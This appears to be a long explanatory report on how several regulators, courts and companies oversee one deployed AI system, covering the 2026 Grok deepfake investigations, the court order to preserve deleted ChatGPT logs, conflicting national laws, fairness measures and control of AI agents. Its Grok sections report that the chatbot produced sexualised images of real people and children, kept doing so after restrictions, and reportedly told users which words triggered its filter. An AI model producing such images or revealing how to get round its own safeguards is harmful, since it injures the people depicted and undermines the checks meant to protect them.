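# Oversight of one deployed AI system by several authorities with conflicting rules

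## How can one AI system answer to several authorities?

Oversight of an AI system means checking what the system does and having some power to change it. Once a system is in public use, that power rarely belongs to one organization. The company that built the system can alter it, the company that put it into a product can switch it off in that product, and regulators and courts in every country where people use it may have laws that apply to it. These bodies often work separately and hardly notice one another. Difficulties arise when several of them act on the same running software at once, under different rules.

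An authority is any body that can give binding orders about an AI system, such as a regulator, court, government department or military command. Overseer is a wider term for anyone who checks or directs the system, including its developer and the organisation using it.

### The parties and their powers

The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. If a hospital buys software that reads X-rays, the hospital is the deployer and the software company is the provider. Users are the people who type the requests or read the results. They may work for the deployer or be members of the public.

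Regulators enforce a particular law across many companies, usually by investigating a company, hearing its side and then deciding. Courts settle disputes about those decisions and issue their own orders when a government or a private person sues. A commanding organisation, such as an army headquarters or a police force, directs the system as part of its own operations. It is also a deployer, but its instructions pass down a chain of command to the staff who run the system, who may have to obey even if the provider disagrees.

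Authorities differ a lot in what they can do. Almost the whole range of powers came up in the case of Grok in early 2026, after people used the chatbot to make sexualised images of real women and children. The American company xAI develops Grok, and the social network X offers it inside its platform.

Some authorities can license a system, so that it can't operate without a permit or registration. After Indonesia blocked Grok, reopening depended partly on formal registration as an electronic system provider, according to *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X* (Jahangir, 2026). Other authorities can inspect a system, either by reading internal files or by trying the product. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, planned to test X and Grok in February and March using accounts and devices managed by its own staff, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced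 a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026).

Regulators also demand data. Ofcom (2026) sent X legally binding requests for information in the week after it opened its case. A company that answers such a request late or inaccurately can expect a fine. The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reported that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had already ordered X to keep all its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026.

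The next powers are to order changes and to impose fines. Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), can serve an enforcement notice and impose a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (ICO, 2026). The most drastic power is the stop order, which Malaysia used on Grok. It is a binding instruction to suspend, withdraw or restrict a system.

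An authority with a strong interest in a system may still hold few of these powers. Ofcom cannot block a website without persuading a court, and it describes the legal bar as high. Canada's privacy commissioner can investigate and publish findings but cannot issue orders or fines. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) cites this weakness as a reason to change the law.

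### Four routes to shared authority

Most obviously, an AI system can answer to authorities in several countries because people use it there. A country's law can apply to an internet service even if the company has no office in the country. Canada's federal privacy law, for example, applies to a foreign company whose activity has a "real and substantial connection" to Canada. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) explains why the law applies to Grok. X Corp., the American company behind X, and xAI both earned money from Canadian users. xAI alone had about 1.3 million daily active users in Canada in February 2026, and personal information travelled across the border in both directions. By that reasoning, nearly any popular chatbot comes under the law of nearly every country with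 a similar test. Jahangir counted at least eight countries that had taken some action over Grok by 26 January.

Authority can also be divided by subject within one country, because one image can raise several legal questions. In Britain, Ofcom is asking whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal images on its platform and took them down quickly. The ICO is asking whether X and xAI had a lawful basis for processing photographs of the people in those images, and whether they built in adequate safeguards. The two regulators are applying separate statutes to the same images, and each could impose its own fine.

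Different levels of government can also oversee the same system, most visibly in the United States. Baltimore took legal action over Grok under its Consumer Protection Ordinance, according to Engadget's *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*. Virginia and Oregon sued under state consumer law, and California's attorney general relied on that state's civil and criminal codes. The EU also divides supervision between the Commission and national authorities.

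The supply chain is the hardest route for outsiders to see. According to the Canadian findings, Grok reaches people in three ways. X Corp. provides a chatbot inside X, called Grok on X. xAI runs an account on the platform, @Grok, which replies when a user mentions it in a thread, publicly if the thread is public. xAI also runs a separate app and website, the standalone Grok. In late December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X. Clicking it took the user from X to xAI's website, where Grok edited the picture, and the user could then post the result on X. An authority with power over only one of the two companies could therefore reach only part of the picture's path.

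Companies can use such a structure to argue that the duty belongs to someone else. Both X Corp. and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that the user who typed the request was the one collecting and disclosing personal information. The commissioner rejected this because the companies had developed, deployed and hosted the tool and made money from it. A similar question has come up in Europe. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out that X has filed three annual reports on the risks of its platform and that none of them assessed Grok. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it, and that X should have included it in the reports in either case.

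### Overlap, gap and conflict

When several authorities oversee one AI system, three different situations can arise. In an overlap, two or more authorities have power over the same conduct. For example, the ICO and Ofcom are both investigating X over the same images, so the company needs two sets of lawyers and two sets of answers. But a chatbot that refuses to make such images would largely satisfy both regulators. The two regulators also coordinate through a standing forum of British digital regulators.

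A gap is conduct that falls outside the law an authority enforces. Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok app, even though it was investigating X over the same kind of image. Gaps are often partial. In this case, the ICO could still examine the standalone app on privacy grounds.

Two authorities' rules directly conflict only if no available action satisfies both. Suppose the Grok data that the Commission told X to keep includes sexual images of children. Possessing such images, including computer-generated ones, is a crime in Britain. Keeping the files could then be a British offence, while deleting them would breach the Commission's order. Exemptions, or the place where X stores the files, might still allow X to comply with both.

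### The Grok investigations

Grok could make images from August 2024, and in July 2025 xAI gave it a stronger model, Grok Imagine, that was better at preserving a real person's face. The scandal came after the "Edit Image" button was added. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, of which roughly 23,000 showed children. The Canadian commissioner took no position on the total. X Corp.'s figure for Canada was 126 posts removed by 6 March, but this included only posts that Canadian users had reported. xAI said it had no reliable way to count the images produced in the standalone app.

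Authorities in several jurisdictions acted over Grok. The European Commission opened a case about the platform's duty to assess and reduce risks (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) traces that duty to Articles 34 and 35 of the act. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2026) started an inquiry under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, which puts one lead authority in charge where several have an interest. The Irish commission is the lead authority for X Internet Unlimited Company (XIUC), which runs X in Europe. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) concerns the same company. In the United States, the California Attorney General sent a cease and desist letter to the developer, xAI (*Attorney General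 Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). Malaysia blocked the service, and Digital Policy Alert's *Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission issued temporary access restriction against Grok* (2026) gives the legal basis.

| Authority | Law | Company | Date (2026) | Power used | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | X | 26 January | Formal investigation | Still open in December; no fine over Grok |
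| Data Protection Commission, Ireland | GDPR, Articles 5, 6, 25 and 35 | XIUC | 17 February | Inquiry as lead authority | No known decision |
| Ofcom, Britain | Online Safety Act 2023 | XIUC | 12 January | Investigation, binding information requests, own tests | Still open in December; narrower since October |
| ICO, Britain | UK GDPR and Data Protection Act 2018 | XIUC and xAI | 3 February | Investigation | No known decision |
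| California Attorney General | State civil, penal and business codes | xAI | 14 and 16 January | Investigation, then a letter demanding a halt and a reply in five days | No known outcome |
| Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Federal privacy law (PIPEDA) | X Corp. and xAI | 15 January | Investigation, findings and recommendations | Breach found on 11 June; "not resolved" at that date |
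| India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, as Jahangir reports | Rules on platforms' legal protections | X | January | Warning | Officials reportedly dissatisfied with X's reply in late January |
| Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission, as Digital Policy Alert records | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, section 233 | X Corp. and xAI | 3, 8 and 11 January | Two notices, then a block | Block ended on 23 January |
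| Indonesia's Ministry of Communication and Digital, as Jahangir reports | Content and registration rules for electronic systems | X | About 10 January | Block | Reopening still conditional on 26 January |

### What changed within days

The Asian governments moved fastest. Malaysia's regulator sent notices to X Corp. and xAI on 3 and 8 January demanding effective technical safeguards, as TechNode Global (2026) reported. X Corp. replied on 7 and 9 January, but the regulator complained that the replies concentrated on users reporting bad content, according to The Vibes' *MCMC temporarily blocks access to Grok* (2026). User reports deal with a picture only after somebody has seen it. Malaysia blocked Grok on 11 January, within a day of Indonesia, and the Philippines announced a ban on 15 January, according to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore. Malaysia restored access on 23 January,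 two days after meeting X's representatives. The regulator relied on X's confirmation that the safeguards were in place, according to its statement quoted in Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026).

xAI changed the product in the same fortnight. On 8 January it stopped the @Grok account from answering requests for sexualised images of identifiable people, and it limited image generation through that account to paying subscribers. On 14 January it applied the same block on sexualised images to Grok on X and the standalone app, for all users. These dates come from the companies' submissions to the Canadian commissioner, who thought the response slow: the companies had started their crisis procedure on 28 December and took more than ten days to bring in the technical measures.

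The authorities acted too close together for each change to be credited to whichever one acted just before it. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, and on 7 January the ICO said publicly that it had contacted both companies. Malaysia's second notice is dated the same day as xAI's first technical restriction. By 14 January two countries had blocked Grok, Ofcom had opened a formal case and California's attorney general had announced an investigation, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reported that day. Newspapers were also covering the story. The combined pressure seems to have worked to some degree, but nothing public shows how much of the change any single authority caused.

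The changes did not end the problem. X Corp. told the Canadian commissioner in March that its "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" had fallen by about half, but the commissioner noted that the original total was unknown. The commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine on all their products until they could demonstrate adequate safeguards. They replied that a suspension was not warranted and kept Grok Imagine running. The commissioner had no power to give orders and could do little more than keep watching, but the companies did agree to quarterly reports, annual outside audits and regular monitoring.

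### Why some inquiries take so long

The formal inquiries in Britain and the EU have run for most of a year, partly because of procedure. Ofcom has to gather evidence, issue a provisional notice if it has reasonable grounds to find a breach, and hear X's full reply before deciding. In October 2026 it had not yet reached the provisional notice stage, and in early December its case page still listed the investigation as open.

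The Commission is no quicker. Vergnolle, writing on 3 December, treats its Grok case as unfinished. Since 2023, the Commission has made preliminary findings of Digital Services Act breaches in 20 cases and has fined three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, a German newspaper report. It defends its pace by saying that its decisions have to survive in court. X, one of the three companies, was fined €120 million on 5 December 2025, before the scandal, over matters such as misleading blue checkmarks and a poor advertising archive (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*).

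A regulator's request can work much faster than a formal decision. In November 2026 the Irish regulator asked X to stop training AI models on information about other people that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered, and X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relies on Politico. This request is separate from the inquiry into sexualised images and from the inquiry that the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened in April 2025 into the use of public posts on X to train Grok. One national authority therefore had at least three lines of work on Grok, all under privacy law.

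### Why the Online Safety Act misses some chatbots

The British parliament wrote the Online Safety Act mainly for services where users see each other's posts, for search engines and for pornography sites. Ofcom explained in February that the Act does not cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases to produce its answers, and it cannot generate pornography.

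When the act applies to a chatbot, it covers only some of the chatbot's output. The duties on illegal content apply to material that users share with one another or find through search. If @Grok posts a picture in a public thread on X, X has to assess the risk and take the picture down if it is illegal. The same picture is generally out of scope if one person makes it in the standalone app without an internet search and never shares it. If it is pornographic, a different part of the act requires age checks to keep children out, but doesn't forbid making the picture. Ofcom therefore opened its case against X and said it could not investigate xAI over the creation of illegal images in the standalone app.

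Other British law did apply to some of this conduct. Sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent, including an AI-generated one, was already an offence, and creating or requesting one became unlawful on 6 February 2026. But those rules apply to the person who makes or shares the image, and a customer's offence does not give Ofcom power over the chatbot company.

Ofcom secured some changes by persuasion. In its update of 14 October 2026, Ofcom credited its contacts with xAI for restrictions in January that blocked the standalone service from showing real people in revealing clothes such as bikinis. Further talks led xAI to block people with British internet addresses from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content with the standalone image tool. The company also stopped its companion chatbots, including one called Ani, from holding sexually explicit conversations with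 British users. The January restrictions applied to all users and the later ones only to users in Britain, so pressure from one authority can change a system for everybody or only within that authority's borders.

The October update also narrowed the investigation into X. Ofcom had found that some age-restricted pornography on X was still accessible to accounts without proof of age, and X fixed this. Ofcom then dropped its assessment of the child-protection duties, without deciding whether X had broken them, and concentrated on illegal content. This may lead to an earlier decision.

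There is reason to doubt how well Grok's restrictions work. Reuters found that Grok kept producing sexualised images even after being told that the subject had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026). Virginia's investigators reported much the same from a test account shortly before the state sued on 23 November. FOX 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026) reports the complaint's claim that when Grok refused a request, it explained which words had triggered the filter. No court has ruled on Virginia's allegations. The developer, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, told reporters that it had acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, according to AP's *Virginia files 'spicy mode’ lawsuit against Elon Musk’s businesses*.

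Legislators have meanwhile added rules. An EU ban on AI systems that undress people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok* describes it as a response to the Grok scandal. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another provision when it had not yet enforced its existing ones. That seems a fair complaint about the EU, where the Commission already had a law, a case and the power to fine. It carries less weight in Britain, where the act did not cover privately made images, or in Canada, where the commissioner could recommend a suspension but the companies could decline. The Canadian government put forward a bill on 10 June, the day before the Grok findings came out, with safety requirements for social media and AI chatbots.

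## When do two sets of rules truly conflict?

Two rules conflict directly when no available action would satisfy both authorities, the same test used for the stored Grok images. If A and B are the sets of actions that the two authorities allow, a direct conflict means that the sets have no action in common, written A ∩ B = ∅, where ∅ is the empty set.

Whether two sets of rules conflict depends largely on which actions count as available to the operator. An operator can nearly always escape a country's future rules by leaving, so if leaving counts, hardly any rules about running a service conflict. It seems more useful to ask what the operator can do while still serving the same people. Leaving also doesn't resolve conflicts over data the operator already holds, which is one reason disputes about stored records are so awkward.

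### An invented example

Suppose a chatbot's operator keeps a log of each conversation. Authority A requires the operator to keep every log for at least 180 days, so that investigators can find out what the chatbot did. Authority B requires the operator to delete every log within 30 days, to protect users' privacy. The operator cannot follow both rules, however much it spends, because a log kept for 180 days has passed B's 30-day limit.

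Small changes to B's rule remove the direct conflict. In the table, A still requires at least 180 days.

| Authority B's rule | Periods that satisfy both | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Delete within 30 days | None | Direct conflict |
| Keep for at least 30 days | 180 days or more | A is stricter |
| Deletion is allowed after 30 days | 180 days or more | B permits what A forbids |
| Encrypt each user's logs with a separate key | 180 days or more, with the encryption | Both possible, at a cost |

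If one rule is merely stricter, the other allows everything it allows, so the operator can follow the stricter rule everywhere. If one authority permits what another forbids, the operator can decline to use the permission. The operator then loses the benefit of the more lenient law but breaks no rule. However, if the lenient law also gives somebody a right to demand the action, the operator has a duty to do what the other authority forbids.

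It is harder to judge whether two rules conflict when complying with both is possible but expensive. A requirement that takes a large company a week's work could bankrupt a small one, and at some point an action is so expensive that it is not a real option. Complying with both rules can also defeat the purpose of one. The operator might strip the names and text from each log on day 30 and keep the timestamps until day 180. Perhaps B would accept this as deletion and A would accept the timestamps as a log. The operator would then have complied with both rules, but A's investigators would have only timestamps to examine.

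Running different regional versions of the system solves most of the original problem. The operator keeps logs from users in A's territory for 180 days and deletes logs from users in B's territory within 30 days. But splitting users by territory doesn't resolve the conflict for any logs that fall under both authorities. If a patient in B's territory uses a chatbot run by a hospital in A's territory, A might claim authority over the log because of the hospital, and B because of the patient.

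### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

In 2025 an American court put OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in a similar position. The New York Times, eight regional newspapers and the Center for Investigative Reporting were suing the company for copyright infringement. They alleged that OpenAI had trained its models on their articles and that people were using ChatGPT to read the articles without paying. Conversation logs could help test the second allegation, but when a user deleted a conversation, OpenAI normally erased it within 30 days. The publishers suspected that people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were especially likely to delete their conversations.

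The publishers first asked for all the logs in January 2025, and the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused. But she also asked OpenAI to explain why it "can't, as opposed to why you would not" set aside the conversations that users had asked it to delete (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). Her question is close to the test for direct conflict. OpenAI replied that users had asked for deletion, and that many privacy laws in the United States and elsewhere provide for such requests.

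On 13 May Wang ordered OpenAI to start preserving and segregating all output logs that it would otherwise delete, and to continue until the court decided otherwise. The order applied even if a user requested the deletion or privacy laws might require it, and it made no exception for users abroad. If a foreign law required OpenAI to delete a conversation, the order still required OpenAI to keep it.

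OpenAI asked for reconsideration, and Wang refused on 16 May. The judge considered the "can't" question answered because OpenAI had reported taking what steps it could to comply. But OpenAI's compliance showed only that the order was technically possible, since a company may be physically able to keep a file that the law requires it to delete. The judge left open whether the deleted logs differed from the retained ones in any way that mattered, and whether keeping them was proportionate to the needs of the case.

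The court narrowed the order on 27 May by excluding ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. It did not affect the version for universities, or API customers whose contracts said that OpenAI would never store their data. OpenAI put the preserved conversations in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

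On 3 June OpenAI (2025) asked District Judge Sidney Stein, who could overrule Wang, to cancel the order. It argued that it already had tens of billions of conversations from which the publishers could take a sample, and that nobody had shown that the deleted ones were different. It said the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data was irrelevant to their claims. OpenAI also wrote at length about its users' privacy, but the authorities it listed were American cases and procedural rules, news articles and its own web pages. It listed no privacy statute from any country. It argued mainly that the order was excessive, and hardly at all that obeying it would be illegal. Stein upheld the order on 26 June, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025) reports.

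### Did the order conflict with European law?

The order did not directly conflict with OpenAI's promise to delete conversations within 30 days. The company's published policy makes an exception for data it has to keep for legal reasons, so OpenAI could obey the order without breaking its promise. Users who had deleted something intimate could still feel that OpenAI had let them down, and OpenAI told the court that this loss of trust was a serious harm. But that harm is a consequence of complying, which makes this one of the weaker kinds of conflict.

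European privacy law is a harder case. One question in the Q&A that OpenAI published for users was whether the order violated the GDPR. The company avoided the question, replying that it was complying because it had to follow the law and that the Times's demand did not match its privacy standards.

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions. One covers data that must be kept under a legal duty, but the duty has to come from EU law or the law of a member state, so an American court order alone doesn't qualify. Another covers data necessary for legal claims. OpenAI could have relied on that exception for some conversations, but much less easily for every deleted conversation in Europe, particularly while telling the court in New York that almost none of them were relevant. If neither exception applied to a conversation, OpenAI had to erase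 it under one law and keep it under the other, which is a direct conflict. Wang's May orders did not decide the point.

The parties settled most of the problem by agreement. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, ended, as of 26 September, OpenAI's general duty to keep new data. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The preservation order had therefore applied to European users for more than four months. In an update on 22 October, OpenAI described the remaining data as limited user data from April to September 2025.

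Under the agreement, OpenAI would still preserve conversations from accounts associated with nearly 90 website domains listed by the publishers, including British and Spanish ones, wherever the conversations came from. If an employee of a listed Liverpool news site deletes a chat in Britain, two countries' laws may therefore still apply to that one record, as in the invented example of the patient. OpenAI would have a better case for the legal claims exception here, since the publishers had picked out these accounts as likely to matter.

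A separate dispute concerned handing conversations over to the publishers, which is a bigger intrusion than storing them. In November 2025 OpenAI was appealing an order to give the publishers 20 million conversations sampled from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI's Dane Stuckey gave users much the same answer about the GDPR as before and added that the company had removed identifying information.

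### When obeying one country breaks another's law

In the United States, a valid federal law can displace a conflicting state law under the doctrine of preemption. No comparable rule puts one country's law above another's. A court usually applies its own country's law and then decides how much allowance to make for a party that faces punishment elsewhere.

Since the US Supreme Court's decision in *Societe Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), American courts have treated an order to produce evidence separately from the punishment for not complying. A Swiss holding company was suing to recover property that the American government had seized under the Trading with the Enemy Act. The trial court ordered it to produce records from its Swiss bank. The Supreme Court recounts that Switzerland's federal attorney then "confiscated" the records because disclosing them would break Swiss laws on economic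 espionage and banking secrecy. The company produced more than 190,000 documents but could not produce the rest, and the trial court dismissed its case.

The US Supreme Court held that the trial court could order production despite Swiss law, but should not have dismissed the whole case, because the company had acted in good faith and tried to comply. The foreign prohibition did not cancel the American order, but it did affect how the court could fairly treat a company that failed to obey. Operators therefore have a practical reason to keep evidence of their attempts to comply.

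The US Supreme Court's *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. United States District Court* (1987) concerned a light aircraft that crashed in Iowa in 1980. The injured plaintiffs sued the two French manufacturers, both owned by the French state, and asked for documents. France had a blocking statute, a law that forbids complying with certain foreign demands. This one made it a crime to disclose commercial or technical information for use in foreign court proceedings, except through channels such as an international treaty on evidence. The manufacturers argued that the plaintiffs had to use the treaty.

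The court held that the treaty was optional and that a blocking statute does not take away an American court's power to order evidence from a party before it. Judges should instead weigh the interests of both countries in each case, a practice known as comity. The US Supreme Court listed five relevant factors:

- how important the information is to the case
- how specific the request is
- whether the information originated in the United States
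- whether there is another way to get it
- whether refusal would damage important American interests, or compliance would damage important interests of the country where the information is

Four of the nine justices wanted a general presumption in favour of trying the treaty first. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote for them that judges would probably do the case-by-case weighing badly. The OpenAI dispute lends this worry some support. Wang didn't go through the five factors in either of the May orders, though OpenAI didn't cite *Aérospatiale* in its June objection either. An order covering "all output log data" is very unspecific, and the billions of retained conversations offered another source of evidence. But the *Aérospatiale* plaintiffs wanted to see documents, while Wang's order only stopped OpenAI from destroying data.

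### The European blocking statute

Article 5 of the EU's blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in the statute's annex, which include American sanctions on Iran. The regulation applies only to those laws, so companies can't use it as a general excuse to ignore American courts.

The main judgment on it is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2021). Bank Melli, an Iranian state-owned bank with a branch in Germany, bought its telephone and internet services from Telekom Deutschland and always paid on time. In November 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions that barred companies outside America from dealing with listed Iranian businesses. Telekom, whose group earned about half its turnover in the United States, cancelled all the bank's contracts within two weeks. It also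 cancelled those of at least four other companies with links to Iran. A German court made Telekom keep the bank's services running through the notice period, and Telekom then gave notice again without stating a reason.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Article 5 applies even if no American official has ordered a company to comply. Its press release, *The prohibition imposed by EU law on complying with secondary sanctions* (2021), explains that the threat of penalties in the American law is enough to influence companies, so a ban that applied only after an order would not counteract that law. A company may still end a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that it was complying with the sanctions, the company has to prove that it had another motive.

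The test for direct conflict needs an adjustment here, because the European rule covers reasons as well as actions. American law required Telekom to stop serving the bank, while European law prohibited it from stopping because of the sanctions. A company that ended the contracts for ordinary business reasons would satisfy both laws, but a company with no such reasons would need permission to avoid breaking one of them. Two companies could therefore send identical cancellation letters and only one would face a direct conflict.

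European law offers two kinds of relief. A company can ask the Commission for permission to obey the foreign law if disobeying it would seriously damage the company's interests or the EU's. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a German court could cancel Telekom's termination of the contracts only if this would not affect Telekom disproportionately. The German court had to weigh the purpose of the regulation against the likelihood and size of Telekom's losses. The court could also count against Telekom that the company had apparently never asked for permission.

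An operator facing conflicting rules from two countries therefore has a better chance if it raises the problem early and can show that it looked for a way to comply with both, but it still risks punishment by one of them. *Rogers* did not prevent Switzerland from prosecuting people who disclosed the bank's records, and permission from the Commission doesn't reduce the penalty for a company that defies an American sanction.

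### How common are direct conflicts?

Two sets of rules directly conflict only if a company can't satisfy both at once. People often call rules conflicting when they are only different. For example, *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026), a law student's post on Völkerrechtsblog, describes the cost of satisfying "conflicting regulations simultaneously" in the EU, China and South Korea. But most of its examples are duties to assess risks, keep logs and label AI-generated content, which a company with enough money could carry out at the same time.

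The most direct attempt to count conflicts comes from Canada. Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, mapped 127 requirements for AI systems from the federal government and four provinces (Ontario, Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia) and found 23 that overlapped, such as telling people that an organisation is using AI, and only two potential conflicts. First, federal rules favour outside reviewers for some higher-impact systems, while Ontario emphasises internal governance. Second, Quebec's rules apply to all automated decisions using personal information, including ones that the federal rules treat as low-impact. Neither is a direct conflict by the test used here, because an organisation can do both in the first case and follow the stricter rule in the second.

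Etemad describes the requirements as mostly additive, meaning each authority adds duties without contradicting the others. Additive rules can still create a lot of work. In data from 15 organisations, separate assessments for each jurisdiction took 12 to 16 weeks per system, and 60–70% of the resulting paperwork was duplicated.

This finding may not generalise far. Etemad works for the company behind SCITUS, a framework for meeting all the Canadian rules together, and so has some interest in finding them compatible. Some of the rules were also still vague. Ontario's AI provisions still lacked detailed regulations, and British Columbia had only non-binding principles. A principle like "be transparent" can hardly contradict anything. Etemad attributes the lack of major conflicts partly to the early stage of provincial regulation and partly to deliberate coordination by Canada's privacy commissioners.

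The study also describes four types of conflict that organisations have to settle by judgement:

- **Transparency against security.** Publishing the criteria that an AI system uses to sort visa applications would help applicants to game them. Etemad suggests publishing the system's purpose and overall statistics while keeping the details secret, which works unless a law requires the details to be public.
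- **Fairness testing against privacy.** Checking a system for bias requires data about characteristics such as ethnicity, which privacy laws restrict. In Etemad's illustrative immigration scenario, 23% of applicants volunteer the data. The organisation complies with both rules, but it can only partly test for bias.
- **Competing definitions of fairness.** Some mathematical measures of fairness cannot all hold at once.
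- **Performance against fairness.** Making a system fairer can make it less accurate. The same scenario accepts a 2.5% loss of accuracy to eliminate an 8.3% disparity, which is a cost and not a contradiction.

These are mostly clashes between aims, and they could arise under a single authority. The competing definitions of fairness come closest to a direct conflict, and a small invented example shows why. A bank uses AI to assess two groups of 100 loan applicants. In the first group 50 people would repay, and in the second group 20 would. Three common measures of fairness are:

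- *demographic parity*: the bank approves the same share of each group
- *equalized odds*: people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so do people who would not
- *predictive parity*: the same share of approved applicants would repay in both groups

The bank can satisfy any two of these. If it approves exactly the people who would repay, it achieves equalized odds and predictive parity, but it approves 50 people in one group and 20 in the other. If it approves 20 people who would repay from each group, it achieves demographic parity and predictive parity. But a person who would repay then has a 40% chance of approval in the first group and a 100% chance in the second.

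The bank can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds only if it approves people who would repay at the same rate as people who would not. Let p be the chance of approval for people who would repay, and q the chance for people who would not. Equalized odds requires p and q to be the same in both groups. The bank then approves 50p + 50q people in the first group and 20p + 80q in the second, and these are equal only if p = q. In that case, half of the approved applicants in the first group would repay, but only a fifth in the second, so predictive parity fails unless the bank approves nobody.

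If three authorities each required a different measure, an operator could satisfy any two of the rules but not all three. An operator that checked its rules two at a time would miss the conflict. Etemad notes that the Canadian regulations don't say which measure to use, so for now organisations can choose one and explain their choice.

*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) is a wider review, covering more than 40 regulatory documents from the EU, the United States, China, Japan and South Korea. None of the four main difficulties it identifies involves two authorities demanding incompatible things. The closest is that one AI decision can break several laws at once and attract several penalties. This also suggests that conflicts are rare, but only weakly, because the review was not trying to count them.

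Both studies also looked at general laws and guidance, which legislators usually write with exceptions and which companies have time to prepare for. A survey of AI regulations would not have found OpenAI's problem, which came from one judge's order. The judge issued it the day after the publishers' letter appeared on the court's docket, and it applied to users around the world.

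## Who controls a deployed system, and who must answer for it?

OpenAI could obey the order to keep deleted conversations because it ran ChatGPT on its own systems and decided what they erased. Many organisations that use AI could not obey such an order. A hospital or bank often relies on software that another company built, hosts and updates, but a regulator may hold the hospital or bank responsible for what the software does.

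Operational control is the practical ability to run, change, restrict or stop a system. Compliance responsibility is the legal duty to ensure that the system meets a rule, with liability if it does not. An organisation can have either without the other.

### Five powers over a running system

Operational control is really a bundle of powers, and different organisations can hold them:

- training the model and updating it
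- setting the instructions it follows and the filters that block some requests or answers
- giving it access to tools and data
- watching how people use it and what it does
- stopping it

The bundle is easiest to separate in agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps instead of only answering questions. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) divide an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model plans. The harness turns the model's output into actions, feeds the results back to the model, and can make the agent wait for a person's approval. The scaffold connects the model to particular tools, memory and services.

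A hospital's booking agent might use one company's model, a second company's harness and the hospital's own appointment records. The second company can't retrain the model, but it can make the agent wait for a receptionist's approval before cancelling anything. Patients would probably notice that more than most changes to the model.

Monitoring an agent gives people less control over it than they might expect. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) draws on the work of Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied how people supervise automated machines. In Sheridan's account, a supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors the machine, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Monitoring is the hardest of these to keep up, because people's attention drifts. The paper gives the example of an agent that handles dozens of items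 of a researcher's correspondence an hour. The agent would be of little use if the researcher had to check every reply.

They conclude that people should do more of the supervising in advance, by writing the agent's rules and the conditions in which it has to stop and ask. The argument is philosophical, and they did not test it. If it's right, an organisation that can watch an agent but can't set its instructions has little control over it.

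An agent can also be stopped too late to prevent harm. In *Regulating AI Agents*, a legal analysis of the EU AI Act, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out that returning a system to an earlier state works only if there is a safe state to return to. For example, switching off an agent doesn't retrieve patient records it has already emailed to the wrong address.

### Who holds each power

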